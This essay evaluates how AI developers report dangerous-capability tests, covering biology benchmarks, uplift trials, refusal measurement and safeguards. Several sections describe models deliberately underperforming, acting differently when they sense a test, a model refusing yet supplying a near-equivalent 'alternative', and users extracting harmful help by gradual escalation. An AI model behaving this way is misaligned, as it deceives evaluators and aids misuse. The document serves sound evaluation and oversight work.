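The Opus 4 report includes a test called "Bioweapons knowledge questions", written by the consulting firm Deloitte. It has 33 questions on biological weapons and on specific steps in turning a biological agent into a weapon. The questions are private, so readers have only Anthropic's description of them.

Under STREAM, Anthropic gets a full point for stating the number of questions, assuming that the 33 make up the whole test. It gets 0 for example questions and elicitation. The lack of an example matters most here, because readers can't tell whether the questions ask for facts that any textbook contains or ask the model to plan a difficult procedure and fix its mistakes. A high score would be far more worrying in the second case. Anthropic could have shown which kind of test it was by publishing one question with the pathogen blacked out.

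The small number of questions also makes the score imprecise. Suppose a model answers half of the 33 questions correctly. If they are a random sample of all the questions the testers could have asked, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 33, or about 0.087. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 percentage points, in each direction. The model's true score on the wider subject could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 67 percent. If Anthropic had set its threshold at 60 percent, a score of 50 percent would not establish with 95 percent confidence that the model was below it.

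To halve the margin of error, the testers would need four times as many questions, or 132. The margin on the difference between two models' scores would be larger, about 24 points, if their results were independent. Because both models answer the same questions, the real margin is often smaller, but outsiders can calculate it only if the developer publishes results for each question.

Running the same test many times averages out the variation in a model's answers from one attempt to the next, but it does not reduce the chance that the testers happened to pick 33 easy questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, is unusually open about this. It warns readers that its confidence intervals combine error from both sources without separating them.

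STREAM itself is weak on this point because it lets developers choose how to measure uncertainty. One of its model answers describes an imaginary test on which an AI system averages 47.3 percent over 10 runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95 percent interval from 42.1 to 52.5. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 5 points, almost exactly the published margin, so the interval seems to cover only the variation between runs. The best run scored 68.8 percent by answering 7 more questions correctly than average, which implies a test of about 33 questions. The choice of questions could then add as much as 17 points of error in either direction. A developer who copied this model answer would get full credit for an interval that might be less than a third as wide as it should be.

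### Reports from 2026

The researchers who graded the 2025 reports had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and they called for similar studies of later models. By October 2026 nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of a 2026 report or a second version of the standard.

A much broader audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that basic details are still scarce. It used software to collect more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the temperature. Where a developer and an outside party had reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers none. Most of the benchmarks measure general ability, so the figures are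 weak evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations, and software may miss details that appear in a long report. Still, the developers' omissions in biology look like part of a wider habit that the special dangers of biology cannot explain.

Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 gives some idea of what has changed. The grades below are my own judgment of how well the report addresses the three gaps described above when it covers its five automated biology tests.

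The report would still get 0 on example questions, since Anthropic printed none. But Anthropic described two newer tests in enough detail to convey much of what an example would. One, run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, gives the model RNA sequences with numerical scores from an unnamed experiment. The model must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Readers can tell that this requires data analysis and design, not just memorized facts.

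Elicitation would get half a point for the two newer tests. For the RNA test, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, standard scientific software and a million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and recorded eight attempts. It described the other test in similar detail, but published neither the full prompts nor settings such as temperature. For the three older tests, it referred readers to its earlier model reports. Those tests would get 0 under STREAM's single-document rule, although readers could consult the earlier reports.

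Falsification is still the weakest of the three. Anthropic set at least one "benchmark of notable capability" for each of the five tests, and Opus 5 met or exceeded at least one on four of them. But Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons, which requires a model to replace the scarce experts needed to develop them. It based this on further evidence that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, was still stronger in the field. Since a model can meet benchmarks on most of the tests without changing the verdict, readers cannot learn from the benchmarks what would change it. Three of the five tests mattered less because they concern a lower threshold, for known weapons, and Anthropic already applies that threshold's protections as a precaution.

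McCaslin and colleagues warn that the standard can keep rising if a developer judges its models against other models. OpenAI's fixed 2021 comparison avoids this problem. The RNA test has a better reference point, because 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology had taken it, each with two to three hours. Anthropic introduced new ways of scoring that test and explained why, but kept the old ones for judging whether the model had passed the benchmarks.

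The report has other gaps by STREAM's criteria. On one of the older tests, Opus 5 scored 0.802, barely above the benchmark of 0.80, but Anthropic's text gives no margin of error. For each test, Anthropic reported the highest score from several snapshots of the model taken during training and from a helpful-only version. This is cautious because the highest of several scores tends to overstate ability, but the scores for different tests may come from different versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, is clearer, specifying that results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted.

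Anthropic also disclosed that it had run no expert red-teaming or uplift trials on Opus 5, because the model did not advance beyond Mythos 5. Skipping these tests would not lower Anthropic's score under STREAM, which grades only the benchmarks a developer chose to report.

Some of the missing details would take only a few sentences to report. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio says it tested two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filters for biological content switched off. From this, readers can tell roughly which models the evaluators used, how long they had and whether one important safeguard could have lowered the scores. Under STREAM's rules, OpenAI would get credit for these facts only if it repeated them in its own report.

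## What it takes to rule out a dangerous capability

When a developer publishes a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, it usually wants readers to conclude that the model could not help much with an attack, even in the wrong hands. This is an inability claim. The conclusion follows from the score only if four premises hold:

1. The test is easier than the harmful task.
2. The testers brought the model to its best performance.
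3. The version they tested had no safeguards hiding its ability and was at least as capable as the version the company released.
4. The model scored below a limit that the developer had fixed in advance.

If any of these is false, a dangerous model could have produced the same low score.

### A test easier than the harmful task

A test is "easier" than a harmful task only if any model that could do the task could also pass the test, so failing the test rules out the task. For example, a model that cannot find the mistake in a failed experiment probably cannot guide a novice through a virology experiment. Failing a harder test does not rule out the task, because a model could fail to solve every open research problem in virology and still explain methods that have been in textbooks for decades.

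A report has to identify the attack the developer has in mind and explain why an attacker would need the skill the test measures. It also has to include a sample question, as STREAM requires, so that readers can judge the test's difficulty for themselves.

The premise can fail because the tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model's training may give it a very different mix of abilities from a human's. A model might do badly on a virology question because it misreads a photograph of a gel, yet give excellent advice to someone who can describe the gel in words. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a task may be able to pick up the missing skill from material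 in its prompt. The testers may also have studied the wrong attack, and a model that is useless for that one could be useful for another.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the existing biology tests are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It attributes this largely to how uninformative the tests are, and it considers the danger plausible. Weak tests would give the same results whether or not the danger was real, so the lack of strong evidence is not reassuring, though a developer could quote it as if it were.

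### The model's best performance

In an early round of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, which are common flaws in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. Barnett and Thiergart report that when a project called Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, the model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent when it could try several times. A developer with a limit of 50 percent would have cleared the model after the first test but not after the test with the better scaffold.

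To support a claim that testers reached a model's best performance, a report needs to include the elicitation details that STREAM lists and describe any extra training. Showing how the score changed as the testers put in more effort would help even more. If the score was still rising when they stopped, they had not reached the model's best performance.

Outsiders sometimes find the shortfall by comparing results. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) gives an example from part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older version. The difference in elicitation changed the score ten times as much as the change of model did. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when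 it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like these that tests can set only a lower bound on a model's ability. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but there is no principled way to tell whether a failure reflects the limits of the model or of the testers.

Taken literally, that would make every inability claim unprovable. For misuse, though, a developer can defend the weaker claim that attackers will not get more out of the model than the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, if the testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model or the ability to train the model further on dangerous tasks. The developer must then prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it publishes the weights, attackers can do everything the testers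 did and have years to improve on it. A national government might match the testers even without the weights. The developer should therefore state in its report which attackers it considered, because a test that rules out dangerous help for amateurs may not do so for a state.

Developers can also leave a margin between their testers' best score and the score that would worry them. This is sensible, but the margin has to be about as large as the improvement attackers might find. In the buffer overflow case, it would have had to be 66 percentage points when scores were based on a single attempt.

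### Ability hidden by refusals

Suppose a test has 100 items and the developer's limit is 40 percent. The model refuses 40 items and solves 30 of the other 60. If the developer counts refusals as failures, the model scores 30 percent and passes as safe. But it solved half of the items it attempted. At that rate, it would have solved 20 of the 40 it refused and scored 50 percent, which is over the limit.

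The higher figure assumes that the refused questions were as hard as the others. They may have been harder, if the most dangerous questions also require the most expertise, or easier, if the model refused textbook questions because they contained an alarming word. Readers who know the number of refusals can work out how much the figure depends on this assumption.

| Refused items the model could have solved | Score without refusals | Against a 40% limit |
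|---|---|---|
| None of 40 | 30% | Below |
| 10 of 40 | 40% | At the limit |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | Above |
| All 40 | 70% | Above |

The developer's conclusion holds only if the model could have solved fewer than 10 of the refused items. With only 9 refusals and 30 items solved, the score would have stayed below 40 percent even if the model had solved all 9. Readers could check this if the report also gave the number of refusals.

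Testing a helpful-only model is a better solution, but a developer's claim to have used one needs checking too. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety organization FAR.AI found that Meta had described some cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails" even though the models kept refusing. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude without specifying how often it refused. Bowen and colleagues propose that a helpful-only model should at least comply with every request it can fulfill.

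Removing refusals can also damage a model, making it seem less capable than the released version. Developers can check for this by giving both versions harmless questions on the same subject. When Bowen and colleagues retrained Llama 3 models to be helpful-only, the models refused much less and kept their accuracy on a multiple-choice chemistry test.

Testing a different version from the one released weakens the case that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the released version might be more capable. Google DeepMind tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, so readers need some evidence that the final version had not gained dangerous abilities. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A low score on a stronger version would support the claim that the weaker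 one lacks the capability.

A model could also hide its ability without refusing by answering badly on purpose. Anthropic accepts in its August 2026 risk report that models could do this on dangerous-capability tests, on human instructions or by their own choice, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. This is a bigger concern if models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic had AI tools examine Mythos 5.2's internal signals during audits of its behavior. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the tools found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

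cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not estimate how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. The direction is hard to guess. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Both findings concern how models behave, so they cannot show how often a model deliberately fails a biology question. A developer making an inability claim needs a direct check, such as training the model on similar questions to see whether its score jumps. Barnett and Thiergart point out that even this check works only where people can supply correct answers to train on.

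### Limits fixed in advance

A developer that sets its limit after seeing the model's score can always choose one the model has not reached. Readers therefore need to know what the limit is, when the developer set it and why it chose that level.

A developer often needs two limits for a test score, because with only one it would have to call an inconclusive score either safe or dangerous. Below the rule-out limit, the developer will conclude that the model lacks the capability, and above the rule-in limit, it will conclude that the model has it. If these limits are 40 and 70 percent, a score of 55 is inconclusive, and the developer has to run a more realistic test or apply the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI chose precaution when it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definitive evidence.

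A test meant to rule out a dangerous capability has to be easier than the harmful task, while a test meant to show that a model has the capability has to be at least as hard. Developers are therefore right that a high score on multiple-choice questions does not prove a model dangerous. But once a model has passed the easier test, the developer can no longer use that test as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

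Before a developer rules out a capability, the whole margin of error in the measurement should also lie below the limit. One way a model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, is by doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic concluded that internal use of Mythos 5.2 had not done so. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate of 1.88 times the normal pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which extends above the limit of 2. When the analysts refitted their data 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. These results make a doubling less likely than not, but they are far from ruling it out.

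The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public. It disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders could argue about the decision in detail because Anthropic had published a number in advance. They argue much less in this way about biology, where the decisive limits are mostly expressed in words.

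### The case against the 2025 reports

Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, wrote his critique in mid-2025, after the reports on OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 models. His main complaint was that the companies published strong results but did not explain how those results led them to conclude that their models were not too dangerous.

OpenAI's report on o3 was the clearest case. The company believed its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats, but could not do so yet. It supported this with four tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. None of these results ruled out the capability, and OpenAI did not specify what result would have shown that o3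 had it.

Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help people through the "key bottleneck stages" of an attack. It mentioned red-teaming but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, which do not measure progress through those stages.

Anthropic accepted that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities, but concluded that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not have them. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman answered that a model can be less capable than a dangerous model and still be dangerous.

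The cyber claims had similar gaps. OpenAI argued partly that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles to be dangerous, although its Deep Research product had solved 70 percent of them without internet access. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, but Anthropic concluded that it lacked the dangerous capability. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest its models were safe, though the company had not published its limits.

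These examples show that the published arguments were missing steps, not that the models were dangerous, and Stein-Perlman did not claim otherwise. He thought that explaining the results and what would change the company's mind "should be easy", while better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort.

Some of his complaints no longer fit the newest reports. Anthropic now treats its leading models as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons, so it no longer has to explain why high test scores don't show that ability. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest cyber level. The remaining claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability concern higher thresholds, such as Anthropic's for novel weapons.

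The complaint about missing limits still holds. Google DeepMind withheld its alert threshold from the Gemini 3 Pro report, which was published after the critique. In November 2026 Mowshowitz asked what results would have made Anthropic place Mythos 5.2 over its threshold for novel weapons, or over a separate cyber level called Tier 2. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that experts without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still has a serious weakness there, but readers can't tell whether a score of 5 would have changed the verdict. Mowshowitz nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's decision about novel weapons.

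Developers also still argue by comparison with earlier models, but in a better form. In its September 2026 report on Opus 5.5, Anthropic noted that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Naming a disqualifying weakness is better than calling a model smaller, because readers can check whether later models still have it. But small differences between models can still add up unnoticed unless the developer also has a fixed limit.

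### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish test results for two versions of each model, one before and one after the company adds safeguards. Results for the first version show what an attacker could do after stealing the model or defeating its protections, and results for the second show what the model will do for someone using the ordinary product.

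A review of company reports on models from 2024 found three gaps. Companies rarely tested a model both with and without safeguards, used inconsistent methods and terms, and often published results too vague to guide policy. OpenAI's report on o1 came closest, comparing results for the two versions. Anthropic mostly reported on the version without safeguards, and Google mostly on the version with them. Meta published only one sentence about its CBRN tests of Llama 3.1, which left unclear which version it had tested.

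The two results together lead to different decisions than either would alone:

| | The released version reliably refuses | The released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | May be safe behind a controlled interface, if the company protects the weights and limits retraining | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

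Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models. To estimate ability, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and graded the answers with another program. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10 to 15 percent.

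GPT-4o and o1 answered 70 to 75 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. If a developer should accept no more than 60 percent, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 could perhaps be offered behind a controlled interface. If the limit is 80 percent, all four models were acceptable. The study could not establish which limit was right, and its refusal figures are rough, since 10 to 15 percent of 39 questions is only four to six answers. Still, the study shows why a developer has to publish its limit as well as both sets of results.

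A developer could object that it only needs to show that a model cannot help with an attack or that it reliably refuses to, since either is enough to prevent harm. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing safeguards on harmless models shows whether they will be ready for dangerous ones, and that knowing a model's hidden abilities helps a company decide how strictly to guard its weights. Their reply is strongest for a model that depends on refusals, because safeguards can fail. A more practical objection is that a helpful-only model is dangerous to keep. Bowen and colleagues accept this risk and recommend tight access controls, which a developer testing for dangerous abilities would need anyway.

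### When the claim rests on safeguards

Once a model passes the tests for a dangerous capability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using that capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its stronger cyber and biology safeguards. Organizations have to apply for Mythos. No benchmark score for the shared model can show that Fable is safe, since Mythos would get the same score. Readers need to know how well Fable's filters work and how Anthropic vets applicants for Mythos.

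Fable's filters block high-risk cyber tasks and most biology research. Older models then answer the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The safety case for Fable therefore also depends on what those two models can do and what they refuse to do.

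In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. The drop could mean that the filters were blocking fewer harmless requests or that they were missing more harmful ones. To tell which, readers need to know what share of harmful requests each version blocks, and what share of harmless ones.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that asks Claude, after each answer, to assess whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should look at it. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations.

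When harmful conversations are rare, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 conversations out of 10 million are harmful and that the stronger classifier is always right. The method would flag 780 of the harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct, which is why the priority score is useful. The published figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both systems missed.

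A failure to break the safeguards needs the same scrutiny as a failure to find a dangerous ability. In its report on Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, its worst category of ways around the cyber safeguards. How reassuring this is depends on the attackers and on what Anthropic would have counted as critical. Bowen and colleagues make the general point that tests of safeguards give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause, because attackers keep inventing new methods.

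Outsiders cannot test a helpful-only model without the developer's permission, but they can try to get past a released model's refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index that does this. It combines four existing tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques, and it also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

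### Why refusing one prompt proves little

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) sets out what is wrong with relying on these tests. The paper covers how models respond to requests rather than what they can do, so it is relevant to safeguards but not to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

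People often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that responds well to the first message can still respond badly by the fifth. In an example from the paper, described by Business Standard, a user planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds innocent, but together they show that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target. Anthropic recommends testing for this with a second AI model that plays the user and reacts to each answer. The tested model should fail if it responds inappropriately at any point.

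Grading whole conversations instead of single answers can produce a much higher failure rate. A model that gives a harmful answer to 2 percent of messages would score 98 percent on a single-prompt test. Over 20 messages, if each answer were independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Answers in a real conversation are not independent, and a user who deliberately escalates may succeed more often than this.

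Two other papers from 2026 test whether length matters in practice. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* tracks the share of safe answers at each turn, including turns after the first unsafe answer. Safety declined over long conversations, and harsher prompts did not seem to be the cause. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* compares eight models' refusal rates in single exchanges and longer tasks. The rates differed by about 6 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more in the longer tasks and four refusing less.

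The second result is weaker evidence against Anthropic's argument than it looks. In the longer tasks, the model worked through a job with tools, without a person gradually pressuring it to comply. The two sets of tests also used different prompts and tools. Single-prompt tests may be a fair guide to whether a model will accept a plainly harmful job, but they are a poor guide to whether it can resist someone who hides the purpose and keeps trying.

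Anthropic also criticizes the refusal rate as a measure. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score but be useless, and in a conversation about suicide a flat refusal could do harm. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, in biology and cybersecurity, the paper recommends that models help with legitimate requests while withholding the operational details an attacker would need. A good report would therefore give both the rate of harmful answers and the rate of unnecessary refusals.

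Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5, published two months before the paper, already included longer conversations. The model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations, and it gave harmless answers to single prompts slightly less often. An overall refusal score would have hidden the improvement on biological weapons, the area with the most severe potential harm.

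Developers usually need another AI model to grade this many conversations. The grader might pass an answer because it opens with a safety warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic and STREAM both recommend checking these graders against human experts. Agreement matters most on the answers that the experts considered harmful.

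## Biological red-teaming and uplift trials

The result of a red-teaming exercise or an uplift trial depends on the model and on who took part, how long they worked, which tools they had and how their work was graded. A developer therefore cannot rerun either one on its next model the way it can rerun a benchmark, with the same questions and answer key.

In the chemistry exercises for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model gave more useful help to people with more expertise. In tests of its successor, Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. A finding such as "the model gave moderate uplift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who received the help.

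Developers still have a good reason to run these tests. Anthropic argues that a quiz cannot show whether people can apply a model's knowledge. But few companies have published an uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven developers and found a trial only at Anthropic.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

For its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

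| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Under Anthropic's limits, a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 or more would create significant additional risk. With a control score of 25 percent, those limits correspond to scores of 70 and 125 percent.

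Epoch AI objected that a score of 125 percent makes sense only if the scale goes above 100, and Anthropic had not given the scale's range. If the scale stops at 100, the highest possible multiple was 4, so even a perfect plan would have fallen short of the upper limit. A model could have reached that limit only if the control group had scored 20 percent or less.

Anthropic also expressed the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Epoch AI guessed that it meant the difference between the two scores divided by the assisted score. That fits, because a multiple of 5 gives (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8, but the two limits would then be the same limit in different units. If raw uplift instead meant the assisted score minus the unassisted score, the assisted group would have needed 25 + 80 = 105 percent, which is also above the maximum possible score.

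A later Anthropic trial, for Claude Mythos Preview, seems to have used a scale with a maximum of 1. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary, gives the average scores as fractions, ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68. The scale Deloitte used for Opus 4 remains uncertain, since the task and the rubric may have changed.

Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 was below both limits, but Anthropic considered it too close to the lower one, 2.8, to rule out dangerous help, and applied stronger safeguards. The size of the trial supports that caution. If each group had nine people who each wrote one plan, and "± 13%" is the standard deviation of their scores, the standard error of each average is 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points, and an approximate 95 percent interval for the multiple runs from 1.8 to 3.6. Anthropic does not specify in its account what the ± figures mean. If they are standard errors,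 the interval is much wider.

A limit based on a multiple is also sensitive to who is in the control group. If its nine members had been slightly weaker and averaged 20 percent with the internet alone, the Opus 4 group's score of 63 percent would have been 3.15 times as high, above the lower limit. If they had averaged 30 percent, the multiple would have been 2.1. Readers need to know how the two groups compared before the trial began. Anthropic named the firms that supplied the participants, SepalAI and Mercor, and elsewhere called the participants novices, but did not describe their education or experience.

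Anthropic did publish some useful details. Deloitte had changed its rubric since the previous round, so Anthropic gave an updated multiple of 1.53 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Without that figure, readers could have mistaken a change in grading for a change in the model. Anthropic also disclosed that every participant's plan contained critical failures, so the 63 percent measures partial progress rather than the chance of success.

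Anthropic withheld some biological results and limits as sensitive, though it shared its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Epoch AI accepted that sensitivity might justify withholding the rubric, but not the range of possible scores, which would not help an attacker. Anthropic faced the objection about 125 percent only because it had published limits, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not clearly done for their individual tests. Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying the stronger safeguards.

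The red-teaming of Opus 4 is harder to assess than the trial. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the model over three days, using versions with and without safeguards. Anthropic set no fixed limit and asked for a detailed report on whether releasing the model without the stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. The experts found substantially more risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but the model also made errors that would still have stopped many attackers. The public version of the report is a few sentences long and omits how many experts there were and whether they agreed.

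A planning trial leaves out laboratory work, however well it is reported. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks. According to Epoch AI, people who doubt that chatbots could help amateurs build biological weapons argue that the work takes hands-on skill learned through practice, and that it is hard to get a suitable laboratory without being noticed. A trial in a real laboratory can test the first argument.

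### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Neither group was taught how to do the tasks.

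The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) achieved in the group with AI and 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) achieved in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

This result does not rule out that AI helped. The ratio of the first success rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models making success much rarer or two and a half times as common. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people succeeded that the trial lost most of its statistical power. They calculated afterwards that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

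Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. On the cell culture task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, which they had registered in advance.

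The novices in the AI group could use several leading models, including Opus 4, but they did not clearly do better in the laboratory. In Anthropic's planning trial, access to Opus 4 had multiplied scores by 2.53. The two results are compatible because writing a plan and growing cells are different tasks. If a developer published only planning trials, readers would not know how much its models help with laboratory work.

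Readers of the laboratory trial can check much more than readers of the Opus 4 trial:

- **The participants.** Most were undergraduates, and 84 percent scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.
- **The time.** There were 39 sessions of four hours each, and people attended 37 on average. The 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as failures in the main analysis.
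- **The tools.** The paper lists the models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the dates on which new ones arrived. Their safety classifiers were off.
- **The grading.** Each task had a written standard for success. The assessors received samples from both groups mixed together and did not know which group had produced them.
- **The changes.** The researchers lowered the bar for producing virus to a fifth of the original amount. They did so after the trial but before learning who was in which group, and they disclosed it.
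- **The lapses.** Four people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.
- **The money.** One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

The advisory board, which included specialists in biosecurity and national security, considered the risks of publishing a detailed account of this biological uplift trial and approved its release.

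The trial has limits as evidence about attackers. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

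### SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models

Outside evaluators often get only a week or two with a model before its release, which is too short for a laboratory trial, but they can still report exactly what they did. SecureBio had three PhD scientists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spend about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with GPT-5.5. SecureBio listed the scientists' fields and stated that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the model's refusals.

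SecureBio also found that the model could refuse a request and still help with it. In one planning task, the model declined in every run but sometimes suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A report that counted only refusals would have made the safeguards look better than they were.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of OpenAI's next flagship model before its limited release in June 2026. OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous queries. SecureBio tested a version that OpenAI said was representative of the one it would launch, and a "railfree" version, its term for a helpful-only model. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

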